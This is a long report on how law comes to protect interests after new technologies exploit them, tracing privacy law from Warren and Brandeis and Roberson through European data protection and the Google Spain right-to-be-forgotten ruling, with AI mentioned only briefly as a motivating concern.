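# Anticipating which unprotected human interests AI systems will exploit before law names them

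## What it means for a human interest to lack legal protection

The law protects people's bodies, property and reputations through rules that a person can ask a court to enforce. Many other interests affect how well a person's life goes but have no such rule to protect them. Someone may profit from a person's wish to be left alone, to avoid being fooled or to keep a friendship, in ways that no court will stop. Lawyers and philosophers have written about this problem for well over a century, often because a new machine or business method had made it urgent. Artificial intelligence has revived the subject because AI systems can hold long personal conversations with people, argue with them and infer their states of mind.

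In this report, an interest is anything that makes a person's life go better or worse, whether or not the law protects it. An interest is unprotected against a particular kind of use when the law in force gives no practical remedy for that use. To exploit an interest is to gain from it in a way that harms the person, or that the person would reject if they understood it. The law names an interest when a court, statute or treaty identifies it as something to protect in its own right. The lag is the time between the first documented exploitation of an interest and the first enforceable rule against it.

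### The camera, the newspaper and the right to privacy

The classic American example is privacy. In *The Right to Privacy*, Warren and Brandeis (1890) complained of two developments. Newspapers had turned gossip into a trade and were printing domestic details that reporters could get only by intruding on the home. Photographers had acquired "instantaneous" cameras, which could capture people who had not agreed to sit and perhaps had not noticed. When a portrait needed a sitting, the sitter could refuse, or settle with the photographer what became of the picture. A stranger with the new camera could take the picture without giving the subject that chance. People were already uneasy about photographs. The journalist Lakshmi Gandhi recounts that magazines warned readers they could not know who might end up with their negatives once they handed them over.

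Warren and Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, reviewed the existing legal doctrines and found that none fully protected privacy. Libel and slander law protected a person's reputation, so it usually didn't cover an accurate account of someone's home life. The law gave no compensation for hurt feelings alone if the act that caused them was otherwise lawful. Copyright could stop a publisher from reprinting a person's letters, but not from printing a list of them or some of the facts they contained.

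Contract and breach of confidence came closest. In *Pollard v. Photographic Co.* (1888), an English court stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a customer's portrait because her order for it carried an implied promise that he would not. During the argument, the judge asked what would happen if the photographer had taken the likeness secretly. Her own lawyer conceded that she would then have no contract to rely on.

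Warren and Brandeis argued that judges had long been protecting privacy and calling it property. The common law already let the writer of a letter or diary forbid its publication, and judges explained this as ownership. But they protected a casual note as fully as a valuable poem, and the protection covered facts as well as wording. If a newspaper printed a husband's diary entry about an evening when he and his wife ate apart, it would be exposing a domestic event rather than taking a literary work. In *Prince Albert v. Strange* (1849), the court had even barred a printed description of etchings that Queen Victoria and her husband had made for their own pleasure. Since the protection didn't depend on the paper, the prose or its market value, Warren and Brandeis concluded that the real principle was "inviolate personality" rather than ownership, and that it covered a face or a conversation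 as readily as a letter. Under their proposal, the press could still report matters of public interest, and consent would end the claim, but a publisher could not escape by showing that the story was true or that he meant no harm.

New York's highest court considered the idea twelve years later, in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (Parker, 1902), and rejected it by four votes to three. A flour company had circulated about 25,000 prints of a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a young woman, under the words "Flour of the Family". It had not asked her, and it had the prints posted in shops and saloons. Acquaintances jeered at her, and she took to her bed with nervous shock. She sought an injunction and $15,000. Parker, writing for the majority, reread the English cases and found that each rested on property or a breach of trust or contract, not on injured feelings. He also worried that a principle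 covering portraits would have to cover written descriptions, spoken remarks and even insults. He added that the legislature could forbid the use of pictures in advertising without disturbing the rest of the law. Judge Gray, dissenting, accepted that nobody could now prevent the taking of pictures, but he found it inconceivable that a company could use Roberson's face to sell its wares and she had no remedy.

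The legislature acted on the suggestion in 1903. *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Publicity Law* (Rosenthal and Werbin, 2018) describes the public outcry that preceded the statute, including a *New York Times* editorial that called the practice "savage and horrible". One section of the statute made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Another let that person sue for damages and an injunction. In *Binns v. Vitagraph Co. of America*, a New York court later confirmed that the state had recognised no such right before the act.

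The statute covered the flour advertisement but not the gossip columns that had provoked Warren and Brandeis. New York still recognises no claim for the publication of private facts, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Publication of Private Facts in New York*. In 2024 legislators added likeness and voice to the criminal section, *N.Y. Civ. Rights Law § 50*, but its current text still covers only advertising and trade. The law therefore took at least thirteen years, counting from Warren and Brandeis's article, to protect people from the use of their portraits in advertising, and New York still does not protect them from the publication of true gossip.

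### Interests, claims and rights

Roberson plainly had something at stake before 1903, and the interest theory of rights gives a way to describe it. In the nineteenth century, the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering defined a right as an interest that the law protects. Philosophers now usually discuss the version in *The Nature of Rights* (Raz, 1988), which says that a person has a right if something about that person's well-being is reason enough, other things being equal, to place a duty on someone else.

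Much depends on what counts as "reason enough". People also have an interest in not being insulted, but few think every insult should be grounds for a lawsuit. Parker did not dispute that Roberson had suffered, but he thought her interest could not justify a duty unless many lesser interests did too.

Raz also argues that no right has a closed list of duties, so an old right can justify new duties when circumstances change. For example, he argues that in a modern state with an enormous bureaucracy, the right to political participation justifies a duty on the government to publish its plans before it decides. English law imposed no such duty when he wrote, so he considered it only a moral duty, and a reason for Parliament or the courts to create a legal one. Warren and Brandeis argued similarly about letters and photographs, but they thought the courts already had the law they needed.

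A claim is the intermediate step between an interest and an enforceable right. Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, says that to have a claim, in one common sense, is to have a case that deserves a hearing. Such claims can be stronger or weaker, and a good one can still lose to opposing reasons. A claim is a legal right if legal rules call for its recognition, and a moral right if moral principles do. Feinberg was willing to count unmet needs as claims against the world even when nobody in particular has a duty to meet them, and he called such claims "the natural seed from which rights grow". In 1902 Roberson had an interest and, according to three of the seven judges, a valid claim, but New Yorkers did not gain an enforceable right of the kind she wanted until the following year.

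Feinberg's later work ties rights more closely to interests. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), he imagines that someone spreads a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. He never hears of it and loses no money by it. He argues that he has still suffered an injury, because he has an interest in his good name as such, beyond his interest in not feeling hurt. If he is right, covert acts can injure people who never learn of them, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence that nobody is exploiting anyone.

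The will theory is a serious rival to the interest theory. It holds that a right gives its holder control over other people's duties, including the power to waive or enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* judges that neither theory fits every right that lawyers recognise, and it places Feinberg in a third camp, which stresses the standing to make demands. The interest theory is more useful for studying gaps in the law, because it describes interests, which exist before any right does. The interest theory does not show that whatever the law protects deserves protection. The encyclopedia cites the Iraqi penal code of 1969, which gave husbands a legal right to "punish" their wives.

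### Four kinds of gap

An interest can lack protection because no rule exists. The majority thought Roberson was in this position, which only a new statute or a bolder court could have changed.

In other cases, a rule exists but does not cover the person or technique in question. In *Pollard*, contract bound the photographer the customer had hired, but it would not have bound a stranger who took the same picture from across the street. Warren and Brandeis thought that contract might have been enough protection when it was hard to take a portrait without a sitting. Once newer cameras made that easy, the rule lost much of its value, even though nobody had repealed it.

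Proof is another obstacle. Warren and Brandeis expected that people whose secrets were spread by word of mouth would get no redress unless they could show "special damage", which in slander law means a specific loss. A woman whose neighbour tells others about her marriage may suffer badly but have no such loss to show. The victim of Feinberg's distant libel is in a worse position because he does not know there is anything to prove. Some of these gaps are deliberate. Warren and Brandeis defended theirs by arguing that spoken gossip usually does little harm and that free speech matters more.

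Finally, a rule may exist and cover the case but go unenforced. A commentary from the Olin Foundation objects to Jhering that a law prescribing protection only declares an intention, and that actual protection depends on the power of the legal order. If New York's statute had only its criminal section, using a stranger's face to sell flour would still be an offence, but a prosecutor with more pressing cases could ignore it, and the stranger could do nothing. The statute also has a section that lets her sue, so she can enforce it herself if she can afford to.

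The type of gap matters because a new right does little for people who cannot prove harm, and an interest can seem protected when nobody enforces the rule that covers it. The boundaries between these gaps are also open to argument. Parker saw no rule where Warren and Brandeis saw an old one that could be applied to a new case. The second reading is more often available in legal systems with general clauses (broad rules such as a ban on unfair practices), and to that extent those systems need less forecasting.

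### Why the timing is difficult

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. Collingridge's dilemma, which the British scholar of technology policy David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is a more exact claim about why this is hard to fix. Early in the life of a technology, society could still change it cheaply but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a parliament that worked as fast as engineers would solve only the pacing problem, because it would still have to guess what to prohibit.

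Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma of control, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose errors people can correct, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before anyone understood the particular technology.

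The record since then is better than the bleakest reading of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental and safety hazards, finds that regulators have often done well when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new factory process may be hard to understand, for example, but emit pollutants that regulators already know. Regulation still tends to arrive late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and then catches up. The article finds more trouble where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. AI systems that converse and persuade seem to belong with these harder cases, though lessons from air pollution, which instruments can measure, may not carry over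 to interests such as solitude.

Privacy in New York fits the dilemma only in part. People could see that a company might profit from a stranger's face without understanding photographic chemistry. The obstacle to a remedy in 1902 was a reading of precedent, not an entrenched industry, and the legislature removed that obstacle within about a year. Newspapers, however, were long established and had a strong free-speech argument, which may partly explain why New York law still permits true gossip.

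### The question to be answered

A forecaster has to predict which interest somebody will exploit, by what means, and whether a court or legislature will respond, and can be right on one of these points and wrong on another. Warren and Brandeis identified the interest correctly and had a good idea of the means. They were right that the courts would soon have to rule on portraits, but they expected the common law to supply the remedy, and in New York it did not. Even their successes are less impressive than they seem, because gossip columns and hidden cameras were already in use when they wrote.

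An earlier forecast would have had less evidence to go on, and foresight, meaning organised methods for exploring possible futures, would have to prove useful there. The forecast would also have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Within ten years advertisers will use strangers' photographs without consent, and the state's courts will refuse a remedy" could turn out false, whereas "New technology will threaten privacy" hardly could. Anyone scoring forecasts must also count false alarms, including warnings of exploitation that never came or did not work, since a forecaster who predicts every abuse will eventually be right about some of them. The scoring must also allow for lawmakers who act before any exploitation has occurred. In New York the injury came before the statute, but one case cannot show that rights always arise in that order.

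## Computer records and the rise of data protection

Governments began to regulate computerised records about people before most of the abuses that critics feared had happened. Data protection law, which gives people some control over what organisations record about them, is therefore a harder test of the idea that rights follow exploitation than New York's portrait statute. Its history runs from American warnings in the early 1960s to the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights in 2000.

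### Databank warnings in the 1960s

American organisations could buy electronic data-processing machines from the mid-1950s, but hardly anyone connected them with privacy before 1960. The first warnings came from computer specialists, according to González Fuster (2014) in *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Data Avant la Lettre*. In 1961 Bernard Benson, who ran a Californian company that developed data-processing systems, warned that computers were collecting more and more scattered facts about people without anybody noticing. He said that someone might one day feed all these facts into a single apparatus, and everyone's privacy would then depend on "who or what controls the machine". The writer Vance Packard repeated the warning in *The Naked Society* (1964). He also feared that permanent files would deny people a fresh start after a foolish mistake.

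In 1962 a committee of New York City's bar association proposed an inquiry into new listening and sensing devices. To run the inquiry, it chose Alan Westin, a Columbia University professor who had written about invasions of privacy for years. His book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. Warren and Brandeis had mainly wanted to stop publication, but Westin's definition also covers records that an organization keeps and never shares.

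By then, critics had a proposed national data centre to oppose. Economists wanted the federal government to preserve its data for research, and Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, recommended the centre, though the government never built it. Such proposals would have combined information about individuals that federal agencies held separately. They led Cornelius Gallagher's subcommittee in the House of Representatives, which was investigating invasions of privacy, to add computers to its agenda in 1965.

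Agencies and credit bureaus then held large collections of records, but a single file on each citizen existed only in proposals and warnings. The researchers behind the data centre wanted statistics rather than dossiers, while their opponents were predicting what a later official might do with the same machine.

### The first statutes: Hesse and Sweden

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act on 7 October 1970, and it came into force on 13 October (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Gratulation nach Hessen*, 2020). Hesse had been collecting data on a large scale since 1965 to support long-term economic and social planning, and in 1969 it authorised an integrated computer system for state and local government. According to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), enthusiasm then gave way to worry, as critics thought the system would give the government an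 advantage over parliament and cause citizens to lose their privacy.

Hesse's first data protection commissioner, Willi Birkelbach, described the problem in his first annual report, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972). Offices kept each citizen's basic details in well over a hundred separate card files. This was wasteful, but it also prevented the state from knowing everything, because each department saw only its own cards. An integrated system would remove that barrier.

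The act applied only to public bodies. They had to prevent unauthorized people from seeing, changing, retrieving or destroying computer data, and their staff had to keep what they learned secret. People could demand the correction of false data, but the act gave them no general right to see their own files. Its main invention was the commissioner, whom parliament elected and nobody could instruct. Any citizen could complain to him. He could demand information and propose changes, but he could not order an office to do anything. Birkelbach defended this arrangement, arguing that his job was to detect dangers and warn of them, and that a commissioner with executive powers would have to answer to the administration he was meant to watch.

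Hesse's government said openly that it wanted to prevent harm. Birkelbach quoted the law professor Spiros Simitis, who wrote that safeguards must never be merely a reaction to bitter experience. At the end of 1971 the state's computers fully handled 157 administrative tasks, mostly mass and routine work, and the linking of files had barely begun. The legislature knew that its act would need amending and preferred an imperfect law to a late one. Birkelbach wrote in 1972 that "time is pressing". He warned that once offices had bought expensive machines and reorganised their work around them, parliament would have to fit the law to the machines. Collingridge made much the same argument about entrenched technology eight years later.

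In Sweden, by contrast, organisations were already using the data in ways that people resented. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes how public authorities, especially Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, were selling computerised personal data to companies and individuals. Swedish law made official documents open to anyone, so buyers could obtain information that citizens had supplied for different purposes. The public protested in October 1970, when households had to return their forms for a population and housing census. The questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965, but officials could now use personal code numbers to match computer files, and critics argued that even commonplace details could add up to an invasive picture.

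Ilshammar also counted motions and questions in parliament and found that interest in privacy had been growing since the second half of the 1960s. The count is rough, because some of them concerned a separate dispute about collective membership of the Social Democratic Party. It still suggests that the census brought an existing worry to public attention.

Sweden's Data Act of 1973, the first national data protection law, covered private companies as well as public authorities. *The Data Act 1973* (1996), a translation from the Data Inspection Board of Sweden, gives the text as amended to 1989. Anyone who wanted to keep a computerised file on other people, except for personal use, needed a licence from the board. More sensitive files, such as those on health or political views, also needed its specific permission. The board had to decide whether the file would cause "undue encroachment" on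 privacy, based partly on how much data the keeper wanted, where the data came from and what the people in the file would think of it. People could ask once a year, normally free of charge, what a file contained about them. They could also claim damages for harm caused by false or misleading entries, and anyone who kept an unlicensed file risked a year in prison.

The law let the state's trade in addresses continue. It provided for a state register of names and addresses that private users could use to update their own files or take samples. People who did not want advertising by post could have that noted in the register.

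### Fair information practices

In the United States, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare appointed the Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, which first met in the spring of 1972. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation was its chairman by the time it reported, and its members included a credit-industry manager, state legislators and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. According to the committee's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, most members probably felt no urgency at first. Some expected better access controls to solve the problem. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses and reading similar reports from Canada, Britain and Sweden.

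The committee concluded that record-keeping systems could now affect people much more easily than people could affect the systems. It proposed a federal code based on five principles, which became known as fair information practices:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
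- People must be able to prevent an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- An organisation that keeps or uses personal records must make sure that they are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

These principles regulate the relationship between the person and the record keeper, so the same rules can apply to a hospital and a lender, and no one has to decide in advance which facts are intimate. The committee wanted the code to cover every automated system of personal data, public or private, with criminal penalties and civil remedies. Congress passed a narrower law, the Privacy Act of 1974, which applied similar rules mainly to federal agencies.

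Many people feared that officials would use the Social Security number to assemble dossiers from scattered systems. The committee thought this was harder to do than most laymen realised, but it still recommended limits on the number's use until stronger safeguards existed. It also argued that members of the public who gave up some control over information in return for a service should have a say in the terms.

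### The German census judgment of 1983

In 1982 the West German parliament unanimously passed a census law that required residents to answer questions about their homes, work, education, religion and commutes, among other things, in the spring of 1983. The law also let local authorities compare the answers with their population registers and pass some of them to other public authorities. A boycott movement appeared around the new year. Frohman's *The Politics of Personal Information* describes how the movement made the control of personal data a central political issue within months. Two weeks before the count was due to start, the Federal Constitutional Court stopped it with a temporary injunction.

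The court would normally have waited for officials to demand answers and for lower courts to rule on the demands. freiheitsfoo's *Census Act, BVerfGE 65, 1* (2013), an English translation of the main parts of the judgment, explains why the court made an exception. Officials were to distribute and collect the forms within a few weeks, which left the lower courts too little time to consider the demands properly, and different courts might have reached contradictory results. The exception let the court review the law before anyone had misused the forms.

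Germany's constitution did not mention personal data. The court started from two broad guarantees, human dignity in Article 1 and the free development of personality in Article 2. It had earlier derived a "general right of personality" from these, and had never treated the list of what that right protected as complete. Earlier decisions had suggested that the right let people decide when, and within what limits, to disclose personal matters.

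The court then considered what computers had changed. Officials had once searched paper files by hand, but a computer could keep details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds from any distance and combine them with other collections. This might produce a nearly complete profile of a person who could not check its accuracy or control its use.

The court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to attract attention, even if no official misuses the profile. If they expect the authorities to record their attendance at a meeting, they may stay at home. This would restrict their own development and damage a democracy that depends on citizens taking part. The free development of personality therefore required protection against unlimited collection, storage, use and transfer of personal data. The court called this protection the right to "informational self-determination".

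The German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment made a prediction about behaviour as well as interpreting the constitution. Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues had already used the court's term, "informational self-determination", in a 1971 expert report, according to EFDPO's *A landmark judgment turns 40* (2023), a commemoration by a European federation of data protection officers. Scholars had thus described the interest twelve years before the court recognised it.

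The judgment is best known for stating that "unimportant" data no longer exist under automated processing. German judges had previously pictured private life as a set of concentric spheres, with the strongest protection at the centre. In a 1969 decision on a smaller survey, which Birkelbach quoted in his report, the same court had said that questions about a person's conduct in the outside world usually left the innermost sphere untouched. In 1983 it held that the importance of a fact depends on what someone can do with it, and therefore on why it is collected and what other data it can be linked to. An address looks harmless on a census form, for example, but comparing it with the population register could show that someone had failed to report a move. Under this reasoning, some data can still be more sensitive than others, but nobody can judge how sensitive a fact is without knowing how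 it will be used.

The right had limits, because people live in a community and information about them also reflects social reality. The state could restrict it for an overriding public interest if the restriction was proportionate, a clear statute authorised it and the law provided safeguards against misuse. When the state compelled people to supply data in identifiable form, the legislature had to define the purpose precisely, and officials could collect only the minimum needed for it. Statistics needed different treatment because nobody can list every later use of a census, so the state had to compensate with strict confidentiality, early removal of names and addresses, and rules against re-identifying people. The court added that these safeguards also had a practical purpose, since people who distrust a census give poor answers.

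On this basis the court struck down the comparison with population registers and the transfer of identifiable answers to authorities for administrative use. It upheld transfers for scientific purposes and nearly all of the questions, provided that the legislature added the missing safeguards. It objected to recording by name who was an inmate of an institution, because the director could report only the number of inmates without exposing anyone to stigma.

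In *Roberson*, Parker had refused to derive a new right from older cases partly because he could not see where such a right would end. The German judges had a constitutional clause broad enough to cover the new interest, and they dealt with the same worry by attaching conditions to the right and leaving much of the balancing to parliament. Frohman considers the judgment a cornerstone of privacy law but a flawed one, because it seemed to treat the right as each individual's control over data and paid too little attention to the power relations in which people disclose it. The judgment forced legislatures to revise every major law on the use of personal information in public administration, but the federal reforms finally passed in 1990 largely reflected the priorities of the conservative parties.

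### From the judgment to Article 8

The census took place in 1987 under a revised law, despite a second boycott and another court challenge. Shaw's *Privacy Law and History* traces the court's principles into Germany's revised data protection act of 1990 and then into the European directive of 1995. European law also had other sources. The Council of Europe had opened a data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981, and rules on access, correction and the purpose of a file go back to the Swedish act and the American committee. The European Community also had a commercial reason to legislate, because differences between national laws could obstruct the movement of data between countries. The 1995 directive protected that movement as well as the people recorded in the files.

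The EU Charter, proclaimed in 2000 and legally binding since 2009, separates data protection from privacy. Article 7 protects private and family life, while Article 8 gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Under Article 8, organisations must process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or on another legitimate basis laid down by law. People also have the right to access and correct their data, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. A person can therefore rely on Article 8 even when the data reveal nothing intimate, as the German court's view of "unimportant" data would suggest.

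### Whether exploitation came first

The Swedish case partly supports the claim that rights follow exploitation. Authorities were selling personal data before 1970, citizens objected when they learned of it, and a statute followed within three years of the census protest. Hesse is a counterexample, because its legislature acted while officials were still building the system and said its aim was prevention. The German census judgment is another, because the injunction stopped the count before it began.

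The Nazi government had used official records to identify members of groups it persecuted, and Shaw lists the memory of this among the causes of the 1983 protest. If that persecution counts as the first exploitation of the interest that the German right protects, the right came decades later.

Frohman gives memory a smaller role. Protesters often compared the census to Nazi population policy, and he accepts that the experience of dictatorship made West Germans more sensitive to surveillance. But he argues that they were reacting mainly to new information technology, and that they used the Nazi past to describe dangers for which they had no other terms yet. His view is supported by the fact that Sweden and the United States, which had not lived under Nazi rule, produced similar rules at about the same time. Memory probably does more to explain the strength of the German protest than the content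 of the law.

How well the claim fits also depends on how broadly one defines the exploitation. Governments had misused personal records long before 1970, so legislators already knew the general danger, but they anticipated a particular technique, the automatic linking of files. That took less foresight than discovering an interest nobody had noticed, but it still came early enough to be useful.

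### What the forecasters got right and wrong

Benson's central prediction came true. Organisations now combine facts from scattered sources into profiles, which can reveal a good deal even when each purchase or location means little alone. The American committee was also right to worry about people who must give up information to obtain a service. This exchange is now ordinary on the internet, and users seldom set its terms.

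The early forecasters were less accurate about who would build the profiles. The data centre, the Hesse system and the census were all government projects, and the German court limited its ruling to cases where the state compels people to answer. Companies later did much of the profiling, using data their customers supplied themselves. The Swedish act and the American committee's code did cover private files, and the Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter explained that Hesse left companies out because its rules would have conflicted with federal law or been easy to evade from a neighbouring state. West Germany's federal act of 1977 covered businesses, but Hesse's commissioner oversaw only public bodies until 2011, according to the City of Wiesbaden.

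Legislators also expected computers to remain few and large. A board can license files one at a time when only big organisations can afford to keep them, but not when every small firm has a computer. The Swedish Government's *Integritet, offentlighet, informationsteknik* records that in 1995 the government asked a committee to draft a replacement for the Data Act that would fit the coming European directive. Article 8 does not address Hesse's other fear, that computers would strengthen governments at the expense of parliaments. In EFDPO's view, modern legislation neglects the related principle of keeping powers over information separate.

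The fear of state databanks was well founded. From 1972 West Germany built a national police information network, and officials connected it with the civil administration's main population systems. Other predictions cannot be tested, because the warnings changed what happened. Opposition helped defeat the American data centre, and privacy concerns disrupted West Germany's plan to link its local population registers through a national identity number, so nobody can know whether officials would have abused either system.

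## Search engines and the right to be forgotten

Early data protection law gave people rights against organisations that kept files on them. Search engines made it possible to learn about a stranger without keeping a file. Anyone could type in a name and find an embarrassing fact that a newspaper had lawfully printed years earlier. The interest at stake is being able to leave one's past behind. People had long been able to do this without much help from the law, because neighbours forgot or moved away and few people visited newspaper archives.

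### Older rules about the past

Some legal systems had already protected this interest in cases where people did not forget. French lawyers have debated a *droit à l'oubli*, or right to oblivion, since the 1960s, when a former mistress of the murderer Henri Landru sued over a film that portrayed her. She lost, but in 1983 a Paris court accepted that people caught up in public events could claim such a right as time passed. In 1990, however, France's highest civil court refused to let a woman use the right to stop a new account of facts from a trial that the local press had lawfully reported.

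Other countries wrote rules for people with criminal records. Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a fixed period without reoffending, and the offender need not mention them to most employers. The act excludes the longest sentences and makes exceptions for sensitive jobs, such as work with children. Such rules worked partly because employers had to search court records or back issues of a local paper to find an old conviction. Search engines remove that obstacle, so the rules still apply but protect people much less.

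In *Delete* (2009), the internet law scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger warned that people used to forget by default and remember with effort, but cheap storage and easy retrieval had reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. An American border guard turned Feldmar away in 2006 after looking him up online and finding an article he had written, in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. When Packard worried in 1964 that people would lose the chance of a fresh start, he pictured permanent files held by institutions, not something a person had written about himself that anybody could read.

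Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people set expiry dates on the information they store, after which computers would delete it. He correctly anticipated the interest but not how the law would protect it. The rule Europe adopted five years later left the information online and restricted one way of finding it.

### Mario Costeja González and the auction notices

In January and March 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two announcements of a property auction held to recover social security debts, both naming Mario Costeja González. The newspaper later put its archive online, and a Google search for his name then led to both pages. According to *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a summary on the Estonian human rights site inimoigustegiid.ee, in 2009 he asked the paper to remove them, and it refused.

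He complained to the Spanish data protection agency in March 2010. According to the European Court of Justice's *Google Spain and Google* (2014), he wanted *La Vanguardia* to remove or alter the pages, or to use the tools that let a website keep pages out of search engines. He also wanted Google to stop showing them in its results. He didn't deny the debts, but he said the proceedings had ended years before and no longer mattered.

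In July 2010, the agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper because the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered the announcements' publication to attract as many bidders as possible. It upheld the complaint against Google, reasoning that a search engine operator processes personal data on its own account and can owe a duty even when the original page is lawful. Google challenged this before Spain's National High Court, which asked the European Court of Justice in 2012 how to interpret the 1995 data protection directive. The Spanish judges pointed out that such search technology had appeared only after the directive.

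### The adviser who expected a different answer

Before the judges decide a case like this one, an Advocate General, a lawyer attached to the Court, gives them an independent opinion. In his opinion of 25 June 2013, reproduced in the legal database BAILII, Niilo Jääskinen advised the Court to rule for Google on both main questions.

The first question was whether Google was a "controller", the directive's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Jääskinen thought that a controller must know that it is handling information about people. A search engine copies and indexes pages without distinguishing a debtor's name from other text, so its operator knows only that some pages probably contain personal data. On a literal reading of the definition, he argued, a law professor who downloaded the Court's judgments to a laptop would become a controller of all the personal data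 in them, and nearly anyone with a smartphone would be a controller too. On that reading, a search engine operator would also break the law whenever it indexed a page about somebody's health or religion. He allowed narrow exceptions in which the operator would be a controller, for example if it ignored a website's instruction not to index a page.

On the second question, Jääskinen said that the directive did not contain a right to be forgotten. People could demand erasure of incomplete or inaccurate data, but the notices were neither, and a person's wish to be forgotten was not the "compelling legitimate" ground that the directive required for an objection. He noted that the European Commission had proposed a right to be forgotten in a draft regulation, but he treated the proposal as an innovation rather than as evidence of what the existing law meant.

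Jääskinen's opinion did not bind the judges, but they typically follow much of an Advocate General's reasoning, as *European court lawyer sides with Google* (Sterling, 2013) noted that day. The headline of *EU court rules in Google's favour* (Vincent, 2013) went further, reporting that the right had been "vetoed". Jääskinen was recommending a ruling rather than forecasting one, but anyone who had used his opinion and the Court's usual habits to predict the result would have been proved wrong less than eleven months later.

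Some signs suggested that the Court might reject his view. Every party except Google and the Greek government thought that Google was a controller, and the directive defined the term broadly on purpose. The Court had also held in an earlier case that republishing material from the media counts as processing personal data. However, almost all the parties who had sent written arguments agreed with him that the directive contained no general right to be forgotten.

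### How the Court reached its answer

The Court ruled on 13 May 2014. It began with the directive's definition of processing, which includes collecting, storing, organising and disclosing data. A search engine does all of these. The directive makes no exception for data already published, or for an operator that treats personal data like any other text.

The European Court of Justice then held that Google was a controller because it decides the purposes and means of its own indexing. Google had argued that it did not control the newspaper's page, but the judges thought the relevant activity was the indexing. Unlike the newspaper, Google assembled scattered pages into a structured overview of a person whenever someone searched for their name, which gave the searcher a more or less detailed profile. The German census judges had worried about such profiles when officials proposed to link files,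 but here a private company was making the links for anyone who searched.

Google also argued that its American parent company ran the search engine and that Google Spain only sold advertising. The Court answered that the advertising paid for the search engine and appeared on the same page as the results, so the two activities were inseparable and Spanish law applied.

The Court's most important conclusion was that initially lawful processing of accurate data can become unlawful over time. It based this on the directive's requirements that personal data be relevant, not excessive for the purpose, and kept no longer than the purpose requires. If results for a person's name link to information that is now "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive", the search engine must remove the links. The person doesn't have to show that the results cause harm.

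The Court held that a person's rights to privacy and data protection override, as a rule, both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information through a search for the person's name. The result can differ if the person plays a role in public life. The notices about Costeja were sixteen years old and concerned a sensitive matter. The Court saw no particular public interest in them but left the final check to the Spanish judges.

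Google had to remove the links even though the newspaper could keep the pages. The Court reasoned that a publisher may be able to rely on the directive's exemption for journalism when a search engine cannot. It also thought that people would have little protection if they had to pursue every website that had copied a page, including some outside the reach of European law. A reader can still find the notices by searching for the auction rather than for Costeja, and the judgment itself names him and describes the debt.

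### The free-expression objection

Jääskinen had warned that such a right would sacrifice freedom of expression and information. He argued that a person who looks someone up is exercising a right to receive information and should not get a "bowdlerised" picture of what the web contains. He also objected that a private company would be censoring publishers who had no proper chance to defend themselves. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, Google and the campaign group Index on Censorship described suppressing lawful information as censorship or as a threat to free expression. After the judgment, James Ball of *The Guardian* complained of "a stopwatch on free expression", as quoted by the technology site Techlicious.

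Defenders of the judgment can reply that it deletes no journalism. The article stays on the newspaper's site, and searches on its subject still lead to it. Readers lose the ability to find it by searching for the person's name, which they could not do when the paper printed the notices, and they keep that ability for politicians and others in public life. This reply works well for a private person's old debt but is weaker for a builder with a history of defrauding customers, because a customer who wants to check him will search for his name. The Court also made the objection harder to answer than it needed to be by never citing the Charter's article on freedom of expression and by setting up a presumption in favour of the person who wants the link removed.

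Jääskinen also predicted that search engines would either remove links automatically on request or face an unmanageable number of requests. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, people sent more than 27,000 requests within days of the company opening its form in May 2014, and 1,728,375 requests covering about 6.8 million web addresses by mid-February 2025. The weekly figures imply about 177,000 requests in 2024, against 124,000 in 2018. But Google has not granted requests automatically. It had removed 51.3% of the addresses on which it had reached a decision.

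Private individuals have made about 91% of the requests since 2016, and politicians and officials fewer than 2%. But *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a study of Google's records, found that just 1,000 requesters accounted for 16% of the web addresses submitted, and that many of them were law firms and reputation management services.

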